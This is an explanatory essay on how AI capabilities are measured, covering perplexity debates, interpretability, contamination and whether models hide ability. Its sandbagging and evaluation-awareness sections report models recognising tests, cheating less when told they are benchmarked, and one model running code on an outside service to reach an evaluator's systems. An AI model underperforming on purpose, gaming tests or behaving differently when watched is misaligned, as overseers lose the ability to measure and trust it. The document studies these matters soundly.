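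Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method that puts a model's internal states into words. One copy of the model describes an internal state in ordinary text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. The descriptions again showed Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a line with "rabbit". On 26% of problems in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, they indicated that Claude recognised it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

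However, the descriptions can be wrong, and they sometimes mention phrases that were not in the text. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. A good reconstruction shows that a description carries information about the internal state, but not that every claim in it is true.

### A right answer by another method

Looking inside a model can also reveal that a correct answer shows less than we thought. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two processes running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorised table to find that the sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

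Someone who saw only the answer and the explanation would have credited the model with using the school method, which works for numbers of any length. The experiment doesn't show that the estimate and the table would work for much longer numbers. But they are useful for more than one kind of question. The same part of the table was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement and when it worked out a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

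## Does predicting text demand more ability than the text displays?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of text that people wrote. In "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators" (2023), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this does not limit the model to those people's level of ability, because predicting what somebody will write can be harder than writing it.

His main example is an author who multiplies two prime numbers and prints the product before its factors, as in "10,403 = 101 × 103". The author only had to multiply, but a reader who has seen only "10,403 =" has to find the factors to predict the rest. If the primes have several hundred digits, a computer can multiply them in an instant, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a practical amount of time. Similarly, researchers can run an experiment and write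 down what happened, but a reader who wants to predict the results from the paper's methods section has to understand the subject well enough to foresee them.

Imitating text that lists a large number followed by its prime factors is easier than predicting it, because an imitator can pick its own primes and multiply them. Pretraining scores a model on the tokens that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would have to factor the number, an ability that none of the writers had. But a model may do this task badly, and Yudkowsky himself didn't expect GPT models to factor large numbers.

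### Perplexity

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N).

Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying the inverses gives 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. It did as well as a model that spread its probability evenly over four tokens each time, including the correct one. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

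Instead of perplexity, researchers often report its logarithm, called log-perplexity or loss. With logarithms to base 2, the three tokens have losses of 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2 bits, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2² = 4.

We can measure in bits how much the ability to factor improves prediction. There are 143 three-digit primes, so a reader who knows only that the first factor is one of them has a loss of about 7.2 bits when predicting it. A reader who can factor 10,403, and expects the smaller factor first, has a loss of almost zero. Training therefore rewards a model for learning to factor, but only on the rare lines where factoring helps.

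### The last bits

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern built a broader argument on this kind of reward, describing what a model has to learn as its loss (measured in bits per character) falls.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | nothing yet |
| about 5 | how often letters and spaces occur |
| 3–4 | which words exist, and some punctuation |
| just under 3 | which words tend to occur together |
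| about 2 | enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1–2 | how to sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | what people can do, by Gwern's estimate |

Early progress in training is fast because letter frequencies help a model predict every character. What the model learns later reduces its average loss much less. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream," a model that doesn't understand pronouns and guesses between "he" and "she" adds one bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits each, although no human reader would miss the mistake. Errors such as treating a dead character in a story as alive are rarer still, and Gwern estimates that they add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character of text.

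He concludes that "the last bits are deepest". Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, it can predict text better only by improving at skills such as understanding cause and effect, inferring people's intentions and doing arithmetic. Memorising examples eventually stops working for arithmetic because the training text contains too many different sums, and a general method for addition takes up less of the model's capacity than an ever-longer list of answers.

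Gwern says he long found this argument logically impeccable but unconvincing, because learning such things might have required more text than exists, or impossibly large models. He changed his mind when GPT-3, which its developers had trained only to predict text, could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt.

### People and models at the same task

In 2020 Gwern believed that models still predicted text worse than people did. Estimates of human performance went back to 1951, when the mathematician Claude Shannon used people's guesses of upcoming characters to estimate that English contains 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per character.

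In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared how well people and language models predict text. "Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction", by Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, describes a game in which people read web text and guessed each next token, seeing the right one before they continued. Sixty people made about 18,500 guesses and got 29% right, while GPT-3 got 49% right on the same text. In a second experiment, people judged how likely the real next token was compared with an alternative, and the researchers used these judgements to estimate a human perplexity. It was worse than that of even a small version of GPT-3.

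The comparison is imperfect because people don't normally think about where a tokenizer would cut a word, and because the models had practised on vast amounts of similar text while most of the participants had played only briefly. But practice within the game didn't seem to help much, since the people who made over 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%. The perplexity estimate is less reliable than the count of right guesses because people had to put numbers on their uncertainty. Perplexity heavily penalises misplaced confidence, so a few bad judgements can spoil a score.

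Even with these reservations, a gap of 20 percentage points is large. It means that by 2022 models were already better than people at the task they were trained on, but still worse at most of the work people do with text. Gwern had asked how anyone could deny that a model understands everything if it predicts every string as well as a person does. The Redwood result doesn't meet that condition, because it is an average. A model can beat people on average by being much better at predicting names, set phrases and formatting, and still do worse on the rare tokens that require reasoning.

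### Why low loss may not bring great ability

The blogger nostalgebraist accepted most of the prediction argument but rejected its conclusion. His 2021 draft *larger language models may disappoint you* divides the argument into four steps.

1. Developers can keep lowering the loss by adding computation and data.
2. This could continue until only the true randomness of text is left.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in its training text would have a large share of all human abilities. It could, for example, write a textbook on advanced mathematics or play every part in a debate between leading economists.
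4. The loss falls fast enough for models to become noticeably smarter with an affordable amount of computation.

He agreed with the first three steps. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because the abilities people care about might account for only a tiny part of the loss, just above the minimum set by randomness in the text. Part of any text is unpredictable, however clever the reader is. If a story says that somebody drew a card from a shuffled pack, even the best possible predictor has an average loss of 5.7 bits on which card it was. Nobody knows how much of a model's remaining loss is of this kind, so nobody can tell from the loss alone how much is left to learn.

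The scoring rule also favours breadth. Raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% improves the score by one bit, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. According to nostalgebraist, a growing model therefore fixes its worst weaknesses first and becomes passable at everything before it masters anything. A model that can't factor large numbers may improve its score much more by learning to predict an unfamiliar kind of legal document than by learning to factor.

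janus, another writer who had spent a long time with these models, replied in a comment that small improvements can still produce sudden abilities. Errors add up over a long task, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. If a single bad token ruins a task of 100 tokens, raising the accuracy per token from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from almost zero to 37%.

janus also pointed to a difference between predicting and acting. In pretraining, each prediction starts from text that a person really wrote. When the model writes by itself, it starts from its own earlier output and treats its mistakes as established facts. A good predictor may therefore be a poor author, since nothing in pretraining taught it to recover from its own errors. Reinforcement learning can teach this, because it rewards the result of what the model itself wrote.

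A model that predicts human text sometimes has to reproduce human mistakes, which is another reason not to equate the ability its text displays with the ability it has. nostalgebraist concluded that testing a model with ordinary prompts vastly underestimates what it knows. He suggested fine-tuning the model instead, or making it part of a system that has to use the ability being tested to earn a reward. In OpenAI's published tests, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. He argued that either GPT-3 was much more able than the tests showed or most of its extra size had been wasted.

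#### How the forecasts fared

nostalgebraist expected larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate routine work with language, but they wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, and little would come of their abstract reasoning. He also expected abilities to improve gradually. A few months later he added a correction to that last point, because early results from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, included two on which performance rose suddenly at around 100 billion parameters.

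The forecast about reasoning was wrong. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models began to resolve open mathematical problems once their log-perplexity had fallen from 0.99, for GPT-3.5, to about 0.76. Both figures are averages per token on OpenAI's own code, so they can't be compared with Gwern's per-character figures. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

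Nostalgebraist was less clearly wrong about scale. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 therefore came almost entirely from later stages of training, which the forecast hardly considered. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, so the mathematical results came after improvements in both loss and the later stages of training.

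Forecasts based directly on loss could also be too pessimistic. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains a method based on how much of a model's text a judge must read to tell it from a person's, which increases as the model's loss falls. By this method, if loss kept falling with computation as it had before, a GPT model that wrote humanlike science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Models have since solved research problems for a tiny fraction of that. A useful proof doesn't have to be indistinguishable from a human's, and developers found cheaper ways to improve models than lowering the loss.

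### The 2026 dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress and published his company's figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from the one simple process of training a model to predict or, equivalently, compress a very large body of text. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a computer can store a token in fewer bits if the model assigns it a higher probability.

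Pachocki's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them on code kept out of their training, so they couldn't have memorised it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small.

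In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. A measure of prediction would still work if AI systems took over more of the development.

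On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. The Rupture Brief notes that neither their essay nor Pachocki's provides for outside checks.

#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on December 4 by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

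First, loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. The figures below come from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, The Rupture Brief, 2026) and *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026).

| Model | Log-perplexity after pretraining | Capability score |
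|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3's | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, and much of their lead over GPT-4o came from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives probability zero to every token containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick at once, though perhaps not a subtler one. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other measures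 are easier to game.

Third, companies that can't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

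According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself had acknowledged several problems: the difficulty of comparing companies, the lack of a direct link to practical tests, progress outside pretraining, and the unknown floor below which loss can't fall. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit as one part of a wider set of rules, because even an incomplete limit would slow development.

#### What the number can tell us

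Comparing companies' models is difficult because each company tests on its own code and splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. A model that reads the word as one token has a perplexity of 16 on it, while a model that reads it as two tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, has a perplexity of 4, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to any fixed limit. A fairly simple solution is to test all models on the same text and measure the loss per character.

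Even on the same text, the less accurate of two models can have the lower perplexity, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. For example, one model might get nine tokens out of ten right, giving each a probability of 90%, but give the correct tenth token only 0.01%. Its perplexity is about 2.8. Another might get eight right, giving each 60%, and give the correct token 30% in the other two cases. It makes twice as many mistakes, but its perplexity is only about 1.9.

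The largest gap between perplexity and capability comes from the later stages of training. Ivanov measured it for reasoning models with public weights in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026). Among models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on a combined scale of many benchmarks still rose 52% as fast as the best scores among all open-weight reasoning models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially if a cap led companies to work harder on everything else.

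Perplexity is therefore better evidence of what developers have to build on than of what a finished model can do. It is also of little use for predicting particular abilities. When Pachocki's graph appeared, showing the loss at which various abilities had emerged, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would emerge at which loss.

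## Could a model hold back what it can do?

A model may give a worse answer than it could for three different reasons. It may be continuing a text as the likely author would, and that author may not be very good at the task. Its developers may have trained it to decline or hedge. Or it may be underperforming on purpose.

### Writing as a weaker author would

If a text looks like a careless student's work, the next line probably contains a mistake, so a correct answer would be a worse prediction for a base model to make.

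Some users of GPT-3 suspected this effect in 2020. One wrote a scene in which Stephen Hawking answers simple questions, and asked how many cookies there are on three plates with one cookie each. GPT-3 had Hawking answer eight, then wrote the user's next line, in which the user corrected the answer to three. Another user needed about 20 attempts in a text-adventure game to get GPT-3 to say that four plates with two cookies each hold eight. Somebody else got the right answer by laying the question out like a textbook exercise, which may have helped because textbook answers are more likely to be correct than those of characters in stories. But these are anecdotes, and unlucky random draws could also explain the wrong answers.

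Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give a general account of this behaviour in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A chatbot built on a base model starts from a hidden text that describes a character, such as a helpful, knowledgeable assistant. The model then continues the conversation as that character would.

But the model doesn't settle on one character in advance. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A model answering the questions keeps its answers consistent with its earlier ones without choosing an object at the start. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different one. Similarly, many characters fit the start of a conversation, and each new line rules some of them out.

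Shanahan and colleagues call the model, together with the software that draws its tokens, a simulator. They argue that it is at least as capable as all the characters it can produce combined, so one character's poor answer is weak evidence about what the simulator can do. But no character can be more capable than the model that produces it. A base model that writes as a great mathematician will sound like one, but its proofs may be wrong. Shanahan and colleagues also deny that there is a true self with its own aims behind the characters, so on their view a base model that writes badly in a role isn't hiding anything.

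#### Today's assistants

Their account covers base models, and they say it is unclear how far it applies after reinforcement learning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a trained assistant is still a character. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

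Playing a character can make a trained model less accurate. Marks and colleagues mention a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. The model could probably still have given the current number, but a person who used those names would not have known it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. The panic may have caused the bad reasoning, or a difficult position in the game may have caused both.

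In ordinary use, the effect is probably small. Developers train the Assistant to be accurate, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code rewards correct results whether or not a typical author would have reached them. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes the helpful assistant as a default among the many characters users can ask for. If this default were much weaker than the model behind it, a better role should raise scores a lot. But *Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) found that role prompts mostly moved scores by a few points in either direction on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. On its high-school psychology questions, six models' scores changed by between −1.1 and +2.6 points. Persona prompts made a much larger difference in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, but the interrogators judged mainly style.

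GPT-3 may therefore have made some of its mistakes because it was imitating weak writers. This is rarely a plausible explanation for a current assistant's mistakes, unless something in its prompt or training suggests a less able character.

### Declining and hedging

Hedging can lower a score, just as refusing can. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right if it always gave its best guess, but says it is unsure on 20 of those 70. It will score 50, although its ability hasn't changed.

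In these cases, the developers have chosen to limit what users see, and they often say so. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's documentation, the two products are the same model, but Fable has additional classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content.

Testers can largely avoid misleading refusals by removing the restrictions that cause them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that cybersecurity evaluations normally run without released models' safeguards, so those safeguards can't explain a low score. Refusals also explain little about failures on harmless tasks. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that Mythos is very good at refusing harmful requests without adding many unnecessary refusals.

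### What deliberate underperformance requires

Block imagined a machine with a motive to seem unintelligent. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". To hide an ability from its testers, a model would have to do three things.

To hold back on a test, a model would have to recognise the test and work out what it measures. Failing a history quiz, for example, would not hide its skill at hacking. If the model cannot tell tests from real work, it must either hide the skill from its users too or risk showing it to the testers.

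A model would also need a reason to do badly, because training mostly rewards success. For example, it might expect its developers to delete, retrain or restrict a model that is too good at something dangerous.

Finally, the model would have to underperform consistently and believably. Separate conversations usually share no memory, so in each one it would have to reach the same decision again and fail to a similar degree. It would also have to make the mistakes of a system that lacks the ability, rather than just choose wrong answers. On 100 questions with four options each, a system that guesses gets about 25 right on average, and its chance of getting 10 or fewer is about 1 in 7,000. A score that low would suggest that the model could identify the right answers and avoided them.

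*Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports experiments showing that models can deliberately fail tests they are able to pass. These experiments do not show that models often do so in ordinary tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for a related behaviour, the sabotage of safety research, in four Claude models and found no case in which a model began it unprompted.

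Models also sometimes cheat to raise their scores. In one of AISI's hacking tests, a configuration error had made the task impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. A model that tries this hard to pass is unlikely to be holding back.

### Awareness of tests

Current models are often good at recognising tests. In findings published with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to the news site Help Net Security, Anthropic says such suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

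Models don't always mention that they suspect they are being tested. IAPS reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified AISI's evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The newsletter *The Safety Tests Are Breaking* reports that Anthropic's method of putting a model's internal states into words revealed unspoken suspicion in 16% of safety tests.

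These figures are not evidence that models hide abilities. AISI distinguishes capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it will misbehave given the chance. The 96% figure is about alignment evaluations. A model that suspects it is in one has a reason to behave well, but no obvious reason to pretend that it can't solve a problem. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed similar awareness, Anthropic's researchers compared it to people who are on their best behaviour when they think someone cares.

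A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on the suspicion, or it may try harder, as most students do in an exam. Models also sometimes suspect a test during real use. A comment on *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating* mentions that this happens when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly.

#### Does awareness change behaviour?

A model's awareness that it is being tested sometimes changes what it does. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice began the prompt by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. peralice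 calls these results very tentative. They suggest that Fable 5.2 can look more honest in a test than it is, but they don't suggest that it hides ability.

Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 leave it unclear in which direction the model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge concluded that the model's internal states linked this awareness to a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour or by how much.

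Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in real use. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the objective incorrectly. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing had a substantial effect, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. This suggests that the gap may reflect mistaken ideas about the test more than deliberate underperformance.

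Misunderstanding explains this pattern better than hiding ability does. A model failing on purpose could do so more easily if it knew exactly what the evaluators were looking for. But these tests measured judgement about safety, so they are only indirect evidence about whether models hide other skills, such as mathematics.

### How much weight does the hypothesis deserve?

Deliberate underperformance can explain any failure, so it is a weak explanation of any particular one. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has an ability and always hides it, and a 99% chance that it lacks the ability. The model would fail either way, so even after a hundred failures, the chance that it is hiding the ability is still 1%. To raise that figure, we need observations that would be surprising if the model lacked the ability.

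A score far below chance on a multiple-choice test would be one sign that a model is holding back. Another would be a score that rises sharply when testers disguise the test as real work. A third would be an ability that appears after further training on too few examples to have taught it. The ability could also come from knowledge the model has but doesn't normally express, so its appearance would not prove that the model hid it on purpose.

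Other observations count against the hypothesis:

- The model does equally badly in real work, where it has no sign that anyone is testing it.
- It still fails after further training that rewards success or shows it correct solutions.
- Its mistakes become gradually more common as tasks get harder, and they resemble the mistakes of weaker models.
- It tries to cheat on the very test it is failing.

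The absence of a stated plan to fail is weaker evidence than it used to be that a model is trying its best. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is sometimes aware of being evaluated without saying so. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Someone who believes in hidden ability can always reply that the model saw through the disguise, resisted the training and copied a weaker model's mistakes. Each reply makes hidden ability a less likely explanation, because it assumes that the model has another skill and used it without error.

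#### Small gaps and large ones

A model could easily hide a small part of its ability. To score 70% on a test where it could score 75%, it only has to miss one in fifteen of the questions it could get right. On a test with 100 questions, luck alone often moves a score by five points, so the drop would be hard to notice.

A model that could score 95% but scores 20% has to deliberately miss almost four in five of the questions it could get right. It also has to hide every related skill that would give it away, and keep doing so for all its users. Suppose it has a 99.9% chance of concealing the ability on each task. Its chance of getting through 1,000 tasks without a slip is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, and for 10,000 tasks it is less than 1 in 20,000. A slip on an easy question might pass for luck, but a correct proof of a difficult theorem would not.

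Training makes a large gap between what a model can do and what it shows even harder to sustain. If a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on purpose, reinforcement learning rewards the successes and makes the deliberate failures rarer. A model could avoid this only by never succeeding, because there would then be no successes to reward. Even then, developers could train it on correct solutions written by others.

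A model could most plausibly hide a narrow, dangerous skill that few users ask for. It would have few occasions to reveal the skill by accident, could easily recognise tests of it, and might have a reason to fail them. Hiding an ability in general reasoning or programming is much less plausible, because developers train these skills intensively and people use them every day.

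## When does a high score overstate ability or understanding?

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic. His owner would ask for a sum, and Hans would tap out the answer with his hoof. A committee looked for tricks in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask questions they did not know the answers to, and Hans nearly always failed. He also failed when he could not see the person asking. Pfungst noticed that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question. When Hans reached the right number of taps, they straightened up without realising it, and he stopped tapping when he saw them move.

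Hans was unusually good at reading people. His correct answers would have been good evidence of arithmetic ability only if he had had no easier way to get them.

Language models have also found easier ways to score well on tests. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a benchmark on which a model reads an argument and picks the statement that fits it. BERT, an early language model, did almost as well as people. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" gave away many answers, and when they removed these clues, BERT did little better than guessing. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* (Ananya) describes a similar problem with a test of common sense, which asked what "it" refers to in sentences such as one where a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to "get it repaired".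 A model can pick the roof because people write about repairing roofs more often than about repairing trees. When researchers turned the sentences into nonsense, a model called RoBERTa still got at least 60% right, although guessing would give 50%.

### Contamination

A model may also do well because its training data included test questions or answers. This is called contamination, and it can happen without any intention to cheat. Most benchmarks are public and developers train on much of the web, so the training data can include questions from copied files, blog posts or study notes. Researchers have several ways to look for contamination.

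- They search the training data for the questions. If the developer keeps the data secret, they search the web instead, which shows only that the model could have seen a question.
- They measure how well the model predicts the exact text of the test.
- They hide part of a question and ask the model to restore it.
- They rewrite the questions and check whether the model's accuracy falls.

When testing whether a model has memorised a multiple-choice question, the best part to hide is a wrong answer option. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) explains that nobody can deduce the option's exact wording from the question, so a model that restores it has probably memorised it. However, a model can sometimes infer the hidden option from a pattern in the others.

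*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models this way on 513 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects. On average, the models restored the hidden option word for word in 14% of cases. The study's headline figure of 72.5% of questions showing signs of memorisation includes those in which the model could fill in a single missing word. A good predictor of text can often do that in a sentence it has never seen.

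Even when a model has seen the source of a question, its score may not depend on having seen it. *FrontierOR* (2026) tests models on optimisation problems from 180 published papers. To check for contamination, the researchers gave each model only a paper's title and asked it to describe the problem and the method. Claude Fable 5 seemed familiar with 103 of the papers, and no other model seemed familiar with more than 30. The same models still led on the 74 tasks whose papers no model seemed to know, so familiarity may have raised some scores but does not explain which models led.

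### Old problems in new versions

The best-known tests with rewritten problems are based on GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best models scored over 95% on it, and many researchers suspected that the models had memorised problems from it.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the same style, and kept it secret. The new problems were no harder. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 of them, compared with 4.1 of the old ones. People shown one new problem among four old ones picked it out 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

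The worst models scored about eight percentage points lower on the new problems than on the original ones, while frontier models did about equally well on both. Zhang and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that strong models had learned to solve such problems, whether or not they had seen the test. Their developers might instead have been more careful to keep the test out of the training data, but Mistral Large was the only model in its family without signs of memorisation, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model.

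Even the affected models had done more than memorise answers, because memorisation alone would have let them solve almost none of the new problems. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost six points but still solved more than half. Contamination was not the only cause of the losses, since one of the most affected models showed little sign of having seen the test itself. Its developers may have trained it on very similar material, or chosen the version that happened to score best.

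In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the old problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In a further test, they added a clause to the problems that sounds relevant but isn't. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. For five of the 25 models, the table shows the percentage of problems each one solved.

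| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate the steps in their training data. The results with new names and numbers only weakly support this. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that test with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which explained some of the remaining losses. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt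 formats. Small losses are still possible, since a test based on 100 original problems can easily miss them.

The irrelevant clause had a much larger effect, and Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine it. These models could not be trusted to ignore distracting information. But the failure doesn't show that they could not reason at all, because people make similar mistakes. In a French experiment from around 1980, researchers told schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most of the children combined the numbers to get an answer. School problems rarely contain useless numbers, so both children and models can learn to use every number they see.

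#### Do current models still lose accuracy?

A high score can overstate a model's ability if the model saw the test problems during training. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found strong signs that four small models, with two to four billion parameters, had seen part of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. *RePro* (2026) rewrote problems from the same benchmark and used formal proofs to check that the new versions were valid. Qwen2-1.5B scored 21 points lower on the rewritten problems at the easiest level. Some other models improved, often because the new wording was clearer, so a change in score after rewriting isn't always a sign of memorisation.

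Results for larger models are mixed. When *A2RBench* (2026) replaced the familiar symbols in abstract puzzles with others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 1.7 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 6, but GPT-5-Mini lost 17.4. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026. The evidence on frontier models, including GSM1k and *FrontierOR*, suggests that memorised questions explain little of their lead, although it doesn't rule out some inflation of scores on old public tests.

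### Does the test measure what its name says?

A model can get a high score without cheating and still lack the ability the benchmark is named after. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A driving theory exam, for example, is a valid test of whether someone knows the rules but a poor test of whether they can drive.

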